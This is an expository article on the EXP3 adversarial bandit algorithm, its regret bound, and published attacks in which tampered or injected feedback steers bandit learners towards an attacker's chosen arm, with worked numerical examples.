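# Hijacking EXP3 and other adversarial bandit algorithms through their reported losses

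## Adversarial bandits, regret and the EXP3 algorithm

EXP3 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation") is a randomised algorithm for choosing repeatedly among the same options when each choice reveals only its own outcome. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995) introduced it in *Gambling in a rigged casino*. It is now the standard algorithm for the adversarial bandit problem, in which the outcomes may follow any pattern, including one that an opponent has picked to do damage. A short proof shows that, whatever the pattern, EXP3 does almost as well over a long run as the best single option would have done. But Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, showed that an attacker who can alter the outcomes before they reach such an algorithm can make it pick an option of the attacker's choosing in nearly every round. As the number of rounds grows,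 the share of rounds in which the algorithm picks anything else shrinks towards zero, and so does the average alteration per round. Their argument relies on the algorithm's own guarantee, so this section first explains what EXP3 does and what its guarantee covers.

### The bandit problem

Bandit problems are named after the "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of these machines must decide which one to play with each coin. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) trace the study of such problems to clinical trials in the 1930s, where a doctor must decide which of several treatments to give the next patient. They list modern uses that include ad placement, website design and routing network traffic.

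Suppose a shopping site has room for one featured product on its front page. For each visitor, the site's software picks one of K products to show. The products are the arms, the software is the learner, and each visitor is one round out of T. Every arm has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round. A purchase might count as 0, a click without a purchase as 0.5, and no reaction as 1. Many papers use rewards instead, but a reward is just one minus the loss, so the problem is the same either way.

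The site learns only how a visitor reacted to the product on display, not how the same visitor would have reacted to the others. This restriction, called bandit feedback, makes the problem hard. If the site always shows the product with the best record so far, it may never discover that another one sells better, but if it keeps trying everything, it wastes visitors on products it already has good reason to drop.

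### Fixed distributions and arbitrary losses

In the oldest version of the problem, each arm has a fixed probability distribution, and its reward in each round is a fresh draw from that distribution. If each visitor has a 5% chance of buying one product and a 3% chance of buying another, and those chances don't change, averages over enough visitors will show which product sells better. A common algorithm for this case, UCB (upper confidence bound), calculates the highest average reward that is still plausible for each arm given the data so far, then plays the arm with the highest value. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, with methods of this kind, the learner's shortfall against the best arm can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

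Real losses often have no fixed distribution. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) give online advertising as an example, since rewards there may drift over time. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), the full account of EXP3, starts with a sender who must choose a route through a network for each packet of data. Congestion on each route depends on so many other factors that it may be impossible to find the right statistical model. A shop faces the same problem when a product sells only until the holidays, or when a rival cuts its price.

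The adversarial version makes no statistical assumption about the losses, which can be any table of numbers between 0 and 1, with a row for each round and a column for each arm. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare this setting to a rigged casino whose owner sets the payoff of every machine before every pull, possibly out of malice.

No deterministic algorithm can do well on every such table. An algorithm is deterministic if past choices and losses fully determine its next choice, as in UCB. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a short construction that defeats any such algorithm. Whenever the algorithm is about to play arm 1, the opponent gives arm 2 a loss of 0 and every other arm a loss of 1. Whenever it is about to play any other arm, the opponent gives arm 1 a loss of 0 and every other arm a loss of 1. The learner then loses 1 in every round, or T in total. But in each round exactly one of arms 1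 and 2 has loss 0, so their totals add up to T, and the better of them has lost at most T/2. The learner therefore ends up at least T/2 behind that arm. An opponent who has the algorithm can simulate it and write out the whole table before the first round. The survey *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) credits this impossibility result to Cover, and adds that UCB's good performance on fixed distributions therefore does not carry over to an adversary.

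An opponent who has the code of a randomised algorithm can work out the probability of each arm but cannot predict which one will be drawn. But tossing a coin in every round is not enough. If one of two products always has loss 1 and the other always has loss 0, a site that chooses by coin toss loses T/2 on average over T rounds, while always showing the better product would lose nothing. The algorithm has to shift probability towards the arms that have done well without becoming predictable enough to exploit.

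### Regret

Low total loss is too much to ask of any algorithm, since the opponent could give every arm a loss of 1 throughout. The usual yardstick is regret, which compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight:

regret = (expected total loss of the arms the learner played) − (total loss of the best single arm)

The expectation is over the learner's own random draws. Suppose that over 1,000 visitors, always choosing one product would have lost 900 in total, always choosing the other would have lost 940, and the site expects to lose 915. Its regret is 915 − 900 = 15. The regret is small even though nearly all visitors left without buying anything, because no fixed choice would have done much better.

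Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single arm played in every round. Suppose product A has loss 0 in the first half of the T rounds and 1 in the second, and product B the reverse. Each has a total loss of T/2, so a learner that also loses T/2 has no regret, although a shopkeeper who switched from A to B halfway through would have lost nothing. Auer and colleagues (2002) therefore call the single-arm comparison "weak regret". They also point out that no learner can keep its regret small against every possible sequence of switches.

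An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round shrinks towards zero. Ma and Zhou describe this growth with a regret rate α, at least one half and below 1, such that regret over T rounds is at most a constant times T to the power α. If the constant is 1, the bound over a million rounds is 1,000 loss units when α is 0.5, or a thousandth of a unit per round, and about 251,000 when α is 0.9, or a quarter of a unit per round.

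EXP3 has regret rate one half, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate on arbitrary losses. Auer and colleagues (2002) proved that for any algorithm and any T there is a set of K reward distributions on which the regret is of order √(KT). This is compatible with the logarithmic result of Lai and Robbins, which also uses distributions that stay fixed during play, because Lai and Robbins fix the distributions before letting T grow. In the lower bound, the distributions may depend on T, so the gap between the arms can be just too small to detect in T rounds.

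### How EXP3 works

Most later work, including Ma and Zhou, uses the version of EXP3 that takes losses as input. It keeps a weight for each arm, which starts at 1, and has one setting, a positive learning rate η (eta). Each round has three steps.

1. Divide each arm's weight by the sum of all the weights. The results are probabilities that add up to 1. Draw one arm at random with these probabilities and play it.
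2. Observe the loss of that arm and divide it by the probability the arm had in the draw. The result is the arm's estimated loss. Every other arm gets an estimated loss of 0.
3. Multiply each arm's weight by exp(−η × its estimated loss).

Since exp(0) is 1, the third step changes only the weight of the arm the learner played, and only if the loss was above 0.

The division in step 2 may look odd, because it produces "losses" far above 1. It is there to make up for the missing information. An arm with probability p in the draw gets the estimate loss/p with probability p, and 0 the rest of the time, so the estimate averages

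p × (loss/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = loss.

This estimate is unbiased, which means it is correct on average for every arm in every round, including the arms the learner did not play. If the site shows a product to one visitor in a hundred and the product's loss is 0.5, the estimate is 50 when the product appears and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. However, the estimates vary widely for arms that are rarely played, because the average square of the estimate is the squared loss divided by p.

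In a round with two products, equal weights and η = 0.1, each product has probability 0.50. The site draws product 1, the visitor ignores it, and the loss is 1. The estimated loss of product 1 is 1/0.50 = 2, so its weight falls from 1 to exp(−0.1 × 2), or about 0.82. The weight of product 2 stays at 1, so in the next round product 1 has probability 0.82/1.82, or about 0.45.

If the site now draws product 1 again and sees another loss of 1, the estimate is 1/0.45, about 2.2, and the probability of product 1 drops to about 0.40. If it draws product 2 instead and the visitor doesn't buy, the probability of product 1 climbs back to just under 0.50. If the visitor buys either product, the loss is 0 and no weight changes. In this version of EXP3, a good result therefore doesn't directly raise the probability of the arm that produced it. An arm's probability rises only when the learner plays another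 arm and observes a loss there.

### The regret bound

For any table of losses fixed in advance, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that the expected regret of EXP3 with a constant learning rate is at most

(ln K)/η + ηTK/2,

where ln is the natural logarithm. One way to see this is to follow the sum of all the weights, the method that Auer and colleagues (2002) used in their original proof for rewards. Write p(i) for the probability of arm i in a given round and e(i) for its estimated loss. From one round to the next, the update multiplies the sum of the weights by

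Σ p(i) exp(−η e(i)), which is at most 1 − η Σ p(i) e(i) + (η²/2) Σ p(i) e(i)²,

because exp(−x) never exceeds 1 − x + x²/2 when x is zero or positive. The middle term contains something familiar. Only the arm just played has a non-zero estimate, and its probability cancels, so Σ p(i) e(i) is exactly the loss the learner has just taken. Each loss the learner takes thus pulls the sum of the weights down, apart from a correction that depends on the squared estimates.

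The sum cannot fall too far, however. It starts at K, and at the end it is at least as large as the weight of any one arm, say arm k, which is exp(−η × the total of arm k's estimates). Taking logarithms (with ln(1 + x) ≤ x), adding up over all rounds and dividing by η gives

learner's total loss − total of arm k's estimates ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) × (the sum of p(i) e(i)² over all arms and rounds).

The next step is to average both sides over the random draws. The estimates are unbiased, so arm k's total estimate averages to its total loss, and the left side becomes the regret against arm k. On the right, p(i) e(i)² equals loss²/p(i) with probability p(i) and 0 otherwise, so its average is loss², which is at most 1. Summed over K arms and T rounds, these terms average at most KT, which gives the bound. Arm k could be any arm, so the bound holds against the best one. The argument assumes only that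 the losses lie between 0 and 1. They are the losses used in the update, so the bound applies to regret measured in reported losses.

The two terms pull in opposite directions. With a small η the weights move slowly, and the learner takes a long time to leave a bad arm, which makes the first term large. With a large η the weights jump about in response to noisy estimates, and the second term grows. The two are equal, and their sum smallest, at η = √(2 ln K/(KT)), which gives

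regret ≤ √(2KT ln K).

With two arms and a million rounds, the best η is about 0.00083 and the regret bound is about 1,665. The worked round used an η of 0.1 to make the change easy to see. That value is tuned for a game of about 69 rounds, and over a million rounds it would give a bound of roughly 100,000. With η at 0.00083, the same first visitor would have lowered product 1's probability only from 0.50 to 0.4996, so EXP3 learns through a very large number of very small updates.

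For K = 2 the figures run as follows.

| Rounds T | Tuned η | Bound on regret | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 53 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 0.0083 | 167 | 0.017 |
| 100,000 | 0.0026 | 527 | 0.0053 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00083 | 1,665 | 0.0017 |

The regret bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds makes it only ten times as large. The bound also grows with the number of arms. With ten products and a million visitors, it is about 6,790.

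The tuned η depends on T, which a shop can hardly know in advance. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi remove the need to know T by setting η to √(ln K/(tK)) in round t, so that it shrinks as play goes on. The bound then becomes 2√(KT ln K), about 2,355 in the two-product case. The factor ln K is a small flaw in EXP3, and Neu notes in *Easiness in Bandits* that no better analysis of the algorithm can remove it. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, shows that a related algorithm avoids the factor by using a different formula to turn estimated losses into probabilities. Neither refinement changes how the regret bound grows with T.

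### The original version

Earlier versions of EXP3, published in 1995 and 2002, used rewards and added deliberate exploration. The 1995 paper proved only that regret grows no faster than T to the power two thirds, and the 2002 paper reduced the exponent to one half. In the 2002 version, the learner picks an arm uniformly at random with probability γ (gamma) and otherwise draws from the weights as before. It divides the observed reward by the arm's overall probability to estimate the reward, then multiplies the arm's weight by exp(γ/K × the estimated reward), so γ also sets the learning rate.

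Auer and colleagues (2002) explain the extra exploration by noting that an arm might give low rewards at first and high ones later, and a learner that had stopped trying it would never find out. Their proof also needs the exploration. Rewards increase the weights, so the proof requires an upper bound on exp(x) for positive x. The inequality it uses holds only for x up to 1, so no estimated reward can be too large. The exploration term guarantees this by keeping every probability at or above γ/K. With losses, the exponent is negative and the matching inequality holds however large the estimate, so the proof does not need the extra exploration.

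Their bound is 2.63√(gK ln K), where g is an upper limit on the best arm's total reward. If no tighter limit is known, g is set to T, and for two arms and a million rounds the bound is about 3,100, nearly twice the later figure. Orabona first gives a simple analysis of a version with added exploration, which yields regret of order T^(3/4), and then shows by a tighter analysis that the algorithm achieves order √T without added exploration.

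### Environments that react

The discussion so far has assumed that the table of losses is complete before the first round. Researchers call such an environment oblivious. An adversary who knows the algorithm fully may have chosen the losses to harm the learner, but they do not depend on what the learner actually plays. In an adaptive environment, each round's losses can depend on the learner's earlier choices. For example, a rival shop is adaptive if it cuts its price whenever the site has featured a certain product for a week.

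When the environment reacts to the algorithm's choices, it is unclear what regret measures. The site's regret for not always showing product A is calculated from the losses product A had while the site was showing a mixture of products. If the site had shown product A to every visitor, the rival would have behaved differently and the losses would have been different. The 1995 paper already allowed for reacting opponents, and it called its own definition of regret "a bit strange" in this case. Other definitions, such as policy regret, are meant to account for the reaction.

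A second, more technical difficulty is that when the losses depend on the learner's random draws, it matters whether one takes the average before or after picking the best arm in hindsight. The bound for EXP3 limits pseudo-regret, which takes the average first. The two versions coincide in an oblivious environment, but when the environment reacts to the learner, a bound on pseudo-regret does not necessarily bound the other version, as Auer and Chiang (2016) point out in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*. A modified algorithm, Exp3.P, avoids this problem by mixing in some uniform exploration and adding a small deliberate bias to its estimates. With high probability, its regret in a single run stays at order √(KT ln K), even when the losses respond to past play. Plain EXP3 has no such guarantee for single runs because its estimates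 for rarely played arms are too noisy.

Ma and Zhou work with the simpler case, in which the environment fixes all its losses before play begins. The comparison with the best single arm therefore has its ordinary meaning.

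## What the regret bound promises and where the attacker stands

In Ma and Zhou's model, the attacker is separate from the environment and does not change it. Each time the learner chooses an arm, the attacker alters the resulting loss before the learner sees it.

### Between the environment and the learner

With an attacker present, each round has four steps.

1. The learner draws an arm and plays it.
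2. The environment produces the true loss of that arm.
3. The attacker sees the arm and its true loss, and chooses a reported loss between 0 and 1.
4. The learner receives the reported loss and uses it to update its weights.

On the shopping site, the attacker might be a company that sells product A. The site shows product B, the visitor buys it, and the true loss is 0. Before the learner receives this loss, the attacker changes it to 1, the value for a visitor who did not react. The learner never receives the original loss, so it has nothing to compare the reported one with.

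Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues had put an attacker in the same position in 2020, in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*. They point out that this attacker is more powerful than the adaptive environments of the previous section, which know the learner's past choices but set their losses just before the current one. EXP3's guarantee depends on that order. In the standard problem, as Sato and Ito (2025) describe it in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, the adversary may know the learner's algorithm but must fix the losses of all arms before it knows which arm the random draw will pick.

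The attacker must keep its reports between 0 and 1. This keeps the reports plausible, since a site that records purchases and clicks would notice a loss of 7. It also limits the attacker, who cannot make an arm look worse when its true loss is 1 or better when its true loss is 0.

Ma and Zhou's attacker knows the learner's regret rate α but not which algorithm the learner runs, so the same attack works on any learner with that rate. It chooses each report from what it has seen so far, without knowing future losses. It has less information than the adversary in regret analysis, which may have the algorithm's full code, but it acts after the learner draws its action.

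### A particular arm or high regret

Ma and Zhou call the opponent in regret analysis the "environmental adversary". It aims to cause high regret, regardless of which arms the learner plays. The attacker instead wants the learner to play one particular arm, which may cause high regret or none at all.

Suppose a site can show product A or product B on its front page, and the two sell equally well. Every way of choosing between them then has zero regret, so a no-regret algorithm can show A to every visitor and still meet its guarantee. The site loses no sales, but the company that sells B gets no space on the front page. Ma and Zhou use a case of this kind to show that the attacker's goal and the learner's goal need not conflict.

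The two arms don't have to be equally good. In another of Ma and Zhou's examples, one arm has a loss of 1 in every round and the other a loss of 1 − √T/T. With a million rounds, the better arm's loss is 0.999 per round. A learner that always plays the worse arm loses 1,000,000 in total, while the better arm would have lost 999,000, so the regret is 1,000. EXP3's bound here is about 1,665, so a learner could pick the worse arm in every round and stay within it. The example works for any T, because the regret of always playing the worse arm is √T, and EXP3's bound also grows as √T.

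EXP3 would have trouble distinguishing the two arms, though it would not pick the worse one every time. After a million rounds, its estimated totals for the two arms differ by 1,000 on average. The random draws add noise to that difference with a standard deviation of at least about 2,000, so the worse arm can easily finish with the larger weight.

The bound restricts the learner's choices more when the gap between the arms is larger. If one arm's loss is always higher by the same amount, each round in which the learner plays that arm adds that amount to the regret. EXP3 can therefore play the worse arm at most 1,665/gap times on average.

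| Gap in loss per round | Most rounds on the worse arm, out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 166,500 |
| 0.1 | 16,650 |
| 0.5 | 3,330 |

With a gap of 0.5, the bound guarantees that EXP3 plays the better arm more than 99.6% of the time. An attacker can exploit this by creating such a gap in the reported losses, even if the true losses have no gap or one in the opposite direction.

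### Regret on reported losses and on true losses

EXP3's bound applies to the losses used in the update, and with an attacker present those are the reported losses.

Suppose the attacker fixes in advance a rule, called a template, for the loss it will report for each arm in each round. A simple template leaves the target arm's loss unchanged and reports a loss of 1 for every other arm. Since the environment has already fixed the true losses, the template converts them into a second complete table of losses. The learner receives exactly the feedback it would receive in an unattacked game with those losses. Ma and Zhou's analysis starts from the observation that the learner's regret bound therefore holds for the second table.

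One of their simulations shows how different the two kinds of regret can be. The target arm had a true loss of 0.5 in every round and the only other arm had a true loss of 0, so without the attack EXP3 would have settled on the other arm. The attacker reported a loss of 1 whenever the learner played that arm, and over a million rounds the learner played the target arm about 98.5% of the time. The attack cost was about 14,500. Each intervention changed a 0 to a 1 and added 1 to that total, so the learner played the other arm in about 14,500 rounds.

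| | With true losses | With reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Target arm, total over all rounds | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Rival arm, total over all rounds | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Learner's total | 492,750 | 507,250 |
| Best single arm | rival | target |
| Learner's regret | 492,750 | 7,250 |

A reported regret of 7,250 is less than a hundredth of a loss unit per round, which looks like successful learning. (The tuned EXP3 of the previous section would have kept it below 1,665 on average, so the simulated learner must have run with other settings.) Measured with the true losses, the same choices give a regret of almost half a unit per round. As T grows, the reported regret per round shrinks towards zero while the true regret per round approaches 0.5, so the total true regret grows in proportion to T.

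The tampering changed the learner's own total by only 14,500. Nearly all of the difference in regret between the two columns comes from the arm used for comparison. On the true losses, the learner is compared with an arm that never loses anything, but that arm is the worst available on the reported losses, so the learner does well to avoid it.

### Paying only for the arm the learner draws

Attack cost is the sum over rounds of the difference between the reported and the true loss of the arm the learner played. The template in this simulation raised the rival arm's loss from 0 to 1 in each of a million rounds, a total distortion of 1,000,000. The attack cost was only 14,500, because the learner played the rival arm in only 14,500 rounds. In the other 985,500 rounds, the learner played the target arm and received that arm's true loss.

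The attacker has to intervene less often as the attack takes effect, because each false report makes the learner less likely to draw the rival arm. The regret bound ensures that the learner abandons an arm that looks much worse than another, which limits the number of interventions the attacker needs.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, call this strong corruption. Under weak corruption, the attacker must choose its changes before the draw. They show that one can describe the difference either by when the attacker chooses its changes or by how those changes are counted. An attacker who waits for the draw is equivalent to one who plans a change for every arm beforehand but makes only the change for the arm the learner picks, so only that change counts. An attacker who must commit before the draw has to allow for any arm, so the amount counted in each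 round is the largest change it has planned for any of them. By that measure, the template in the simulation totals 1,000,000, or one unit per round.

A better plan would reduce the attacker's total charge under weak corruption, but the charge would still grow in proportion to T. If that charge is C, tampering can change the learner's total loss by at most C, and any single arm's total loss by at most C. The regret on reported losses and the regret on true losses therefore differ by at most 2C. To make the learner play the target arm in nearly every round of the simulated game, the attacker has to cause a true regret of nearly 500,000, while tuned EXP3 keeps the reported regret at or below 1,665. C must therefore be at least about 249,000, half the difference. An attacker could come close to this figure by raising the rival's loss to slightly above 0.25 and lowering the target's to slightly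 below 0.25 in every round, for a charge of about a quarter of a unit per round, however long the game lasted.

### Why random draws stop protecting the learner

EXP3's random draws defend against weak corruption because most of the attacker's changes fall on arms the learner doesn't draw. An attacker who sees the draw can avoid this by changing only the drawn arm's loss.

The difference is greatest for arms that EXP3 rarely plays. Suppose EXP3 draws the rival arm with probability 0.01, and the attacker wants to raise that arm's estimated loss by 1 per round on average. EXP3 divides each observed loss by the arm's probability, so a false increase of 1 raises the estimate by 100. The attacker makes that change only when the learner draws the arm, about once in a hundred rounds, so the corruption averages 0.01 per round. Under weak corruption, it would have to plan an increase of 1 in every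 round, a hundred times as much corruption for the same effect. Yang and colleagues identify this magnification of false reports about rarely played arms as the weak point and build their defence around it.

In their paper, they prove that for any ε between 0 and 1/8, an attacker with a budget of order T^(1/2 + 2ε) can push EXP3's regret to at least order T^(1 − ε). With ε at 0.05, the budget grows as T^0.6 and the regret as T^0.95. Their attacker aims to cause regret rather than promote a particular arm, but it also acts after the arm is drawn.

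*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a separation between the two models for bandits with fixed reward distributions. It calls changes made after the draw "attacks" and changes made before it "corruption". If the learner knows an upper limit on the tampering, the extra regret is proportional to that limit under corruption and K times as large under attack, where K is the number of arms. As a rough explanation for the factor of K, suppose a learner samples ten arms equally often. A change made to one arm before the draw reaches the learner in about one round in ten, while a change made to the chosen arm after the draw always reaches it.

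The separation is wider if the learner doesn't know the limit. For one of Wang and colleagues' own algorithms, an attack budget of order √T is enough to make regret grow in proportion to T, while a corruption budget would itself have to grow in proportion to T. They don't rule out other algorithms that need a larger attack budget, but for the alternatives they consider, a budget that is a vanishing share of T would still be enough.

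They also compare how much tampering one crude attack requires in the two models. The attacker makes the best arm look worse than the second best whenever the learner plays it. Some algorithms then return to the best arm so rarely that the total tampering grows only as the logarithm of T. An opponent who must act before the draw cannot tell when the learner will return, so it has to alter the best arm in all T rounds. Wang and colleagues conclude that random draws give much less protection when the attacker acts after the draw, citing Exp3.P, the high-probability version of EXP3, as an example.

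Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for bandits where an arm's average reward is a linear function of its known features. If the learner is deterministic, an opponent who moves first can predict its next choice and change only that arm's reward, so weak corruption does as much damage as strong corruption. Weak corruption is less damaging only if the learner randomises and keeps its draw secret until the opponent has acted.

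### Who could tamper like this

The model requires an attacker who can see each choice the learner makes and alter the result before the learner reads it. Someone with write access to the shop's logging software could do both. The published examples are more ordinary and fit the model to different degrees.

The closest fit is an attack on network routing that Yang and colleagues describe. A sender repeatedly chooses a path for its data and learns how long delivery took. The attacker watches the traffic, detects which path the sender has chosen and floods it with dummy packets to slow it down. It therefore acts after seeing the draw and uses resources only on the chosen path. Its budget is the amount of flooding it can do without detection. Flooding can only raise a loss, which is all the simple template requires. The delay is real, so the sender suffers the reported loss as well as learning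 from it, which changes its total loss by at most the attack cost.

Ma and Zhou also mention coupons. A seller can turn some refusals into purchases by offering visitors a discount when the site shows its product. The seller can see from the page which product the site has chosen, and it pays only when its own product is shown. But coupons lower the target arm's loss, and a successful attack makes the site show that arm in almost every round, so the seller would have to keep paying. An attacker who raises a rival's loss instead pays less as the site shows the rival less often. The total cost of coupons stays low in the long run only if their value keeps shrinking.

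Click fraud and fake reviews are the most common examples in this literature. Yang and colleagues cite botnets, networks of hijacked computers that imitate people clicking on advertisements. Both practices are well documented, but neither fits the model closely. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, argue that the usual model gives attackers too much power over genuine feedback, since nobody can keep overwriting the ratings that thousands of real customers submit to a restaurant app. An attacker can at most register fake accounts and add invented reviews. They also argue that the model restricts attackers too much in another respect, because a fake user can review any restaurant, not only the one the app has just recommended.

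This is a strong objection to using Ma and Zhou's result as a description of review fraud. In the simulation, their attacker intervened in only about 1.5% of rounds, but those were all the rounds in which the learner played the rival arm. On a real site, the attacker would have to erase every purchase of the rival product from the records, and it would need standing access to them because it can't predict when the next purchase will come. The objection is much weaker for attacks that flood a network route or break into a logging system.

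### Attackers who can only add fake records

Zeng and colleagues propose a model in which the attacker cannot alter genuine feedback but may add fake records. Each record consists of an arm and a reward within the valid range, and the learner processes it like any other. They measure the size of an attack by the number of fake records and by the total distance between the fake rewards and the true average rewards of the corresponding arms. An attack succeeds if the learner plays the target arm in all but a vanishing share of genuine rounds while both measures are also a vanishing share of T.

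Their basic attack on UCB, the algorithm that plays the arm with the highest plausible average reward, waits until the learner has played each rival arm a few hundred times. It then adds enough fake records with the lowest possible reward to pull the rival's average below a cautious estimate of the target arm's average. UCB also gives arms with few records a bonus, and each fake record shrinks the rival's bonus. With both its average and its bonus reduced, UCB may not play the rival again for the rest of the game. A second version of the attack adds the fake records in small batches with waiting periods between them, since a sudden burst of low rewards might trigger an alarm.

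An experiment with ten films from the MovieLens rating data tested whether an attacker could make UCB recommend the least popular film. Both versions of the attack made UCB choose that film 99.68% of the time over a million rounds. Adding the same fake records at random times reduced this to 0.02%. At least against UCB, an attacker who can only add data can therefore do as well as one who overwrites it, provided the additions are timed correctly.

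Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) restrict the attacker further in *Beyond Reward Suppression*. Companies often start a bandit algorithm with records from past customers, and the attacker can add fake records only to that history. All feedback after launch is genuine. They measure the attacker's effort by the number of fake records. They motivate this setting with research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews.

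If the target arm's true average is well above the lowest possible reward, the number of fake records such an attack on UCB needs grows only as K log T. If the target's average is close to the lowest reward, the smallest successful attack needs on the order of T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3) fake records. About two thirds of these must be high rewards for the target, and the rest are low rewards for the other arms. The high rewards are necessary because genuine low rewards from the target keep arriving after the launch and dilute the fake ones. With ten arms, a million rounds and the noise setting from the paper's experiments, the main term of the formula comes to about 124,000 fake records. That equals about an eighth of the number of rounds, though the share shrinks toward zero as T grows.

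Both papers study learners built for fixed reward distributions, not EXP3. The learners are UCB; Thompson sampling, which plays arms according to how likely each is to be the best; and ε-greedy, which plays the arm with the best average except in a small share of random trials. They use old records to estimate current rewards, so false records continue to distort their estimates. Both papers also assume that the learner accepts every record it receives.

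If the attacker can submit a record for an arm that the learner has not drawn, EXP3 has no proper way to use it, because the update divides the loss by the probability of a draw that never took place. If the software processed the record anyway, it would turn a false loss of 1 for a product shown to one visitor in a hundred into an estimated loss of 100, and the regret bound would no longer apply.

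If the fake users have to visit the site like everyone else, the bound offers some protection. In the earlier example, the true loss is 0.5 for the target and 0 for the rival. Suppose that fake visitors always buy the target and never the rival. Compared with always showing the rival, the site's reported loss is 1 lower each time it shows the target to a fake visitor and 0.5 higher each time it shows the target to a genuine one. Tuned EXP3's regret against the rival is at most 1,665 on average, so the average number of genuine visitors who see the target cannot exceed twice the number of fake visitors plus 3,330. If 10,000 of a million visitors are fake, at most about 23,330 genuine visitors will see the target on average. To reach nearly all of them, the attacker would need to supply about a third of the site's traffic, because each fake visitor uses up a round before the attacker knows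 which product the site will show.

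## Steering EXP3 when the target arm is never at the maximum loss

An attacker who cannot report a loss above 1 cannot make any arm look worse than one whose loss is already 1. Hijacking the learner is therefore easiest when the target arm's loss always stays some distance below 1. Ma and Zhou start with this case, assuming that the target's true loss is at most 1 − ρ in every round, for some fixed ρ (rho) above 0. If the target's loss never exceeds 0.5, for example, ρ is 0.5. They assume nothing about the other arms, which may have a loss of 0 in every round.

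### The attack

The attacker uses the simple template from the previous section, which leaves the target's loss unchanged and gives every other arm a loss of 1.

Suppose a shopping site chooses between products A and B, and the attacker wants it to show A. The losses over four rounds might be as follows.

| Round | True loss of A | True loss of B | Template for A | Template for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
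| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the site shows A, B, B and A, its software receives losses of 0.5, 1, 1 and 0. The attacker changes only the loss in round 2, from 0.5 to 1, so the attack cost is 0.5. B's true loss in round 3 is already 1, so it needs no change.

The attacker must know which arm is the target and that 1 is the largest possible loss. The template does not depend on the number of rounds, the number of arms or the learner's regret rate, and the attacker doesn't have to remember earlier rounds or predict later ones. The value of ρ determines how well the attack works, but the attacker doesn't need to know it.

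### Why the learner's guarantee still applies

Two hypothetical copies of the same learner use the same random numbers. One plays in the real environment and receives its losses through the attacker. The other plays in an environment with no attacker, where the true losses are those in the template.

Both copies start with equal weights, so they draw the same arm in round 1. They receive the same loss, because the attacker reports the loss that the template lists for that arm. Their weights are therefore still identical after the update, and they draw the same arm in round 2. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the two copies make identical choices throughout the game. Anything the regret bound implies about the copy without an attacker therefore also holds for the copy under attack.

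This argument depends on bandit feedback, because a learner that could also see the losses of arms it did not play might notice that B's losses change whenever it plays B. The argument also requires the template to be complete before the first round. The environment has already fixed A's losses, and the template's entries for B are all 1, so the learner's actions cannot alter the table. The attacker acts after the draw, but it only reveals an entry already in the table. Every entry also lies between 0 and 1, as the regret bound requires.

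EXP3's guarantee covers every table of losses between 0 and 1. A designer cannot easily exclude this one, because it describes an ordinary problem with one decent arm and several terrible ones. The learner cannot tell whether an attacker wrote the table, so if it failed to settle on A here, it would also fail when the same losses arose without an attacker.

### The limit on non-target plays

The proof of Ma and Zhou's theorem is short. Let N be the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays a non-target arm, and let M × T^α be the learner's regret bound, where M does not depend on T. For tuned EXP3 with two arms, α is one half and M is about 1.67.

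In each round when the learner plays a non-target arm, it receives a loss of 1. The target's loss in that round is at most 1 − ρ, so the learner falls behind the target by at least ρ. In all other rounds it plays the target and falls behind by nothing. Its reported regret is therefore at least ρN. Since the regret bound applies to the reported losses,

ρN ≤ reported regret ≤ M × T^α, and so N ≤ M × T^α/ρ.

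The expected attack cost is also at most N, because the attacker changes nothing when the learner plays the target and can change the loss of any other arm by at most 1. Since α is below 1, both the share of rounds spent on other arms and the cost per round shrink towards zero as T grows, which is what a hijack requires.

For tuned EXP3 with two arms, a million rounds and ρ = 0.5, the limit is about 3,330 non-target plays, the same as for a true gap of 0.5. With ten arms, it is about 13,580, or less than 1.4% of all rounds. These limits apply to the average over the learner's random draws, so a single run can exceed them. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. In the two-arm case, it implies that a run has at most a 10% chance of more than 33,300 non-target plays.

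The assumption about ρ fails for nearly every product on a site where each round is a single visitor and a visitor who does not react counts as a loss of 1. Such products have a loss of 1 in many rounds. The proof can be extended to this case if the target's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The learner chooses its arm before the target's loss in that round can affect the choice, so each non-target play still adds 1 minus the target's average loss to the expected regret. If 5% of visitors would buy A and the rest would ignore it, A's average loss is 0.95 and ρ is effectively 0.05. The limit then becomes 33,300 non-target plays out of a million.

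When losses follow no fixed distribution, a low average loss for A is not enough to make the attack work. Suppose A's loss is 1 in the first half of the game and 0 in the second. Its average is 0.5, but in the first half the template gives both products a loss of 1 in every round. These equal losses don't favor A, so EXP3 will on average show B to half of the visitors in that half, or a quarter of all visitors.

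The limit grows in proportion to 1/ρ as the target gets worse. The 2026 attack by Zeng and colleagues plants fake records before UCB starts. The number of records in that attack grows faster, with the inverse square of the distance between the target's average reward and the lowest reward, unless that distance is extremely small.

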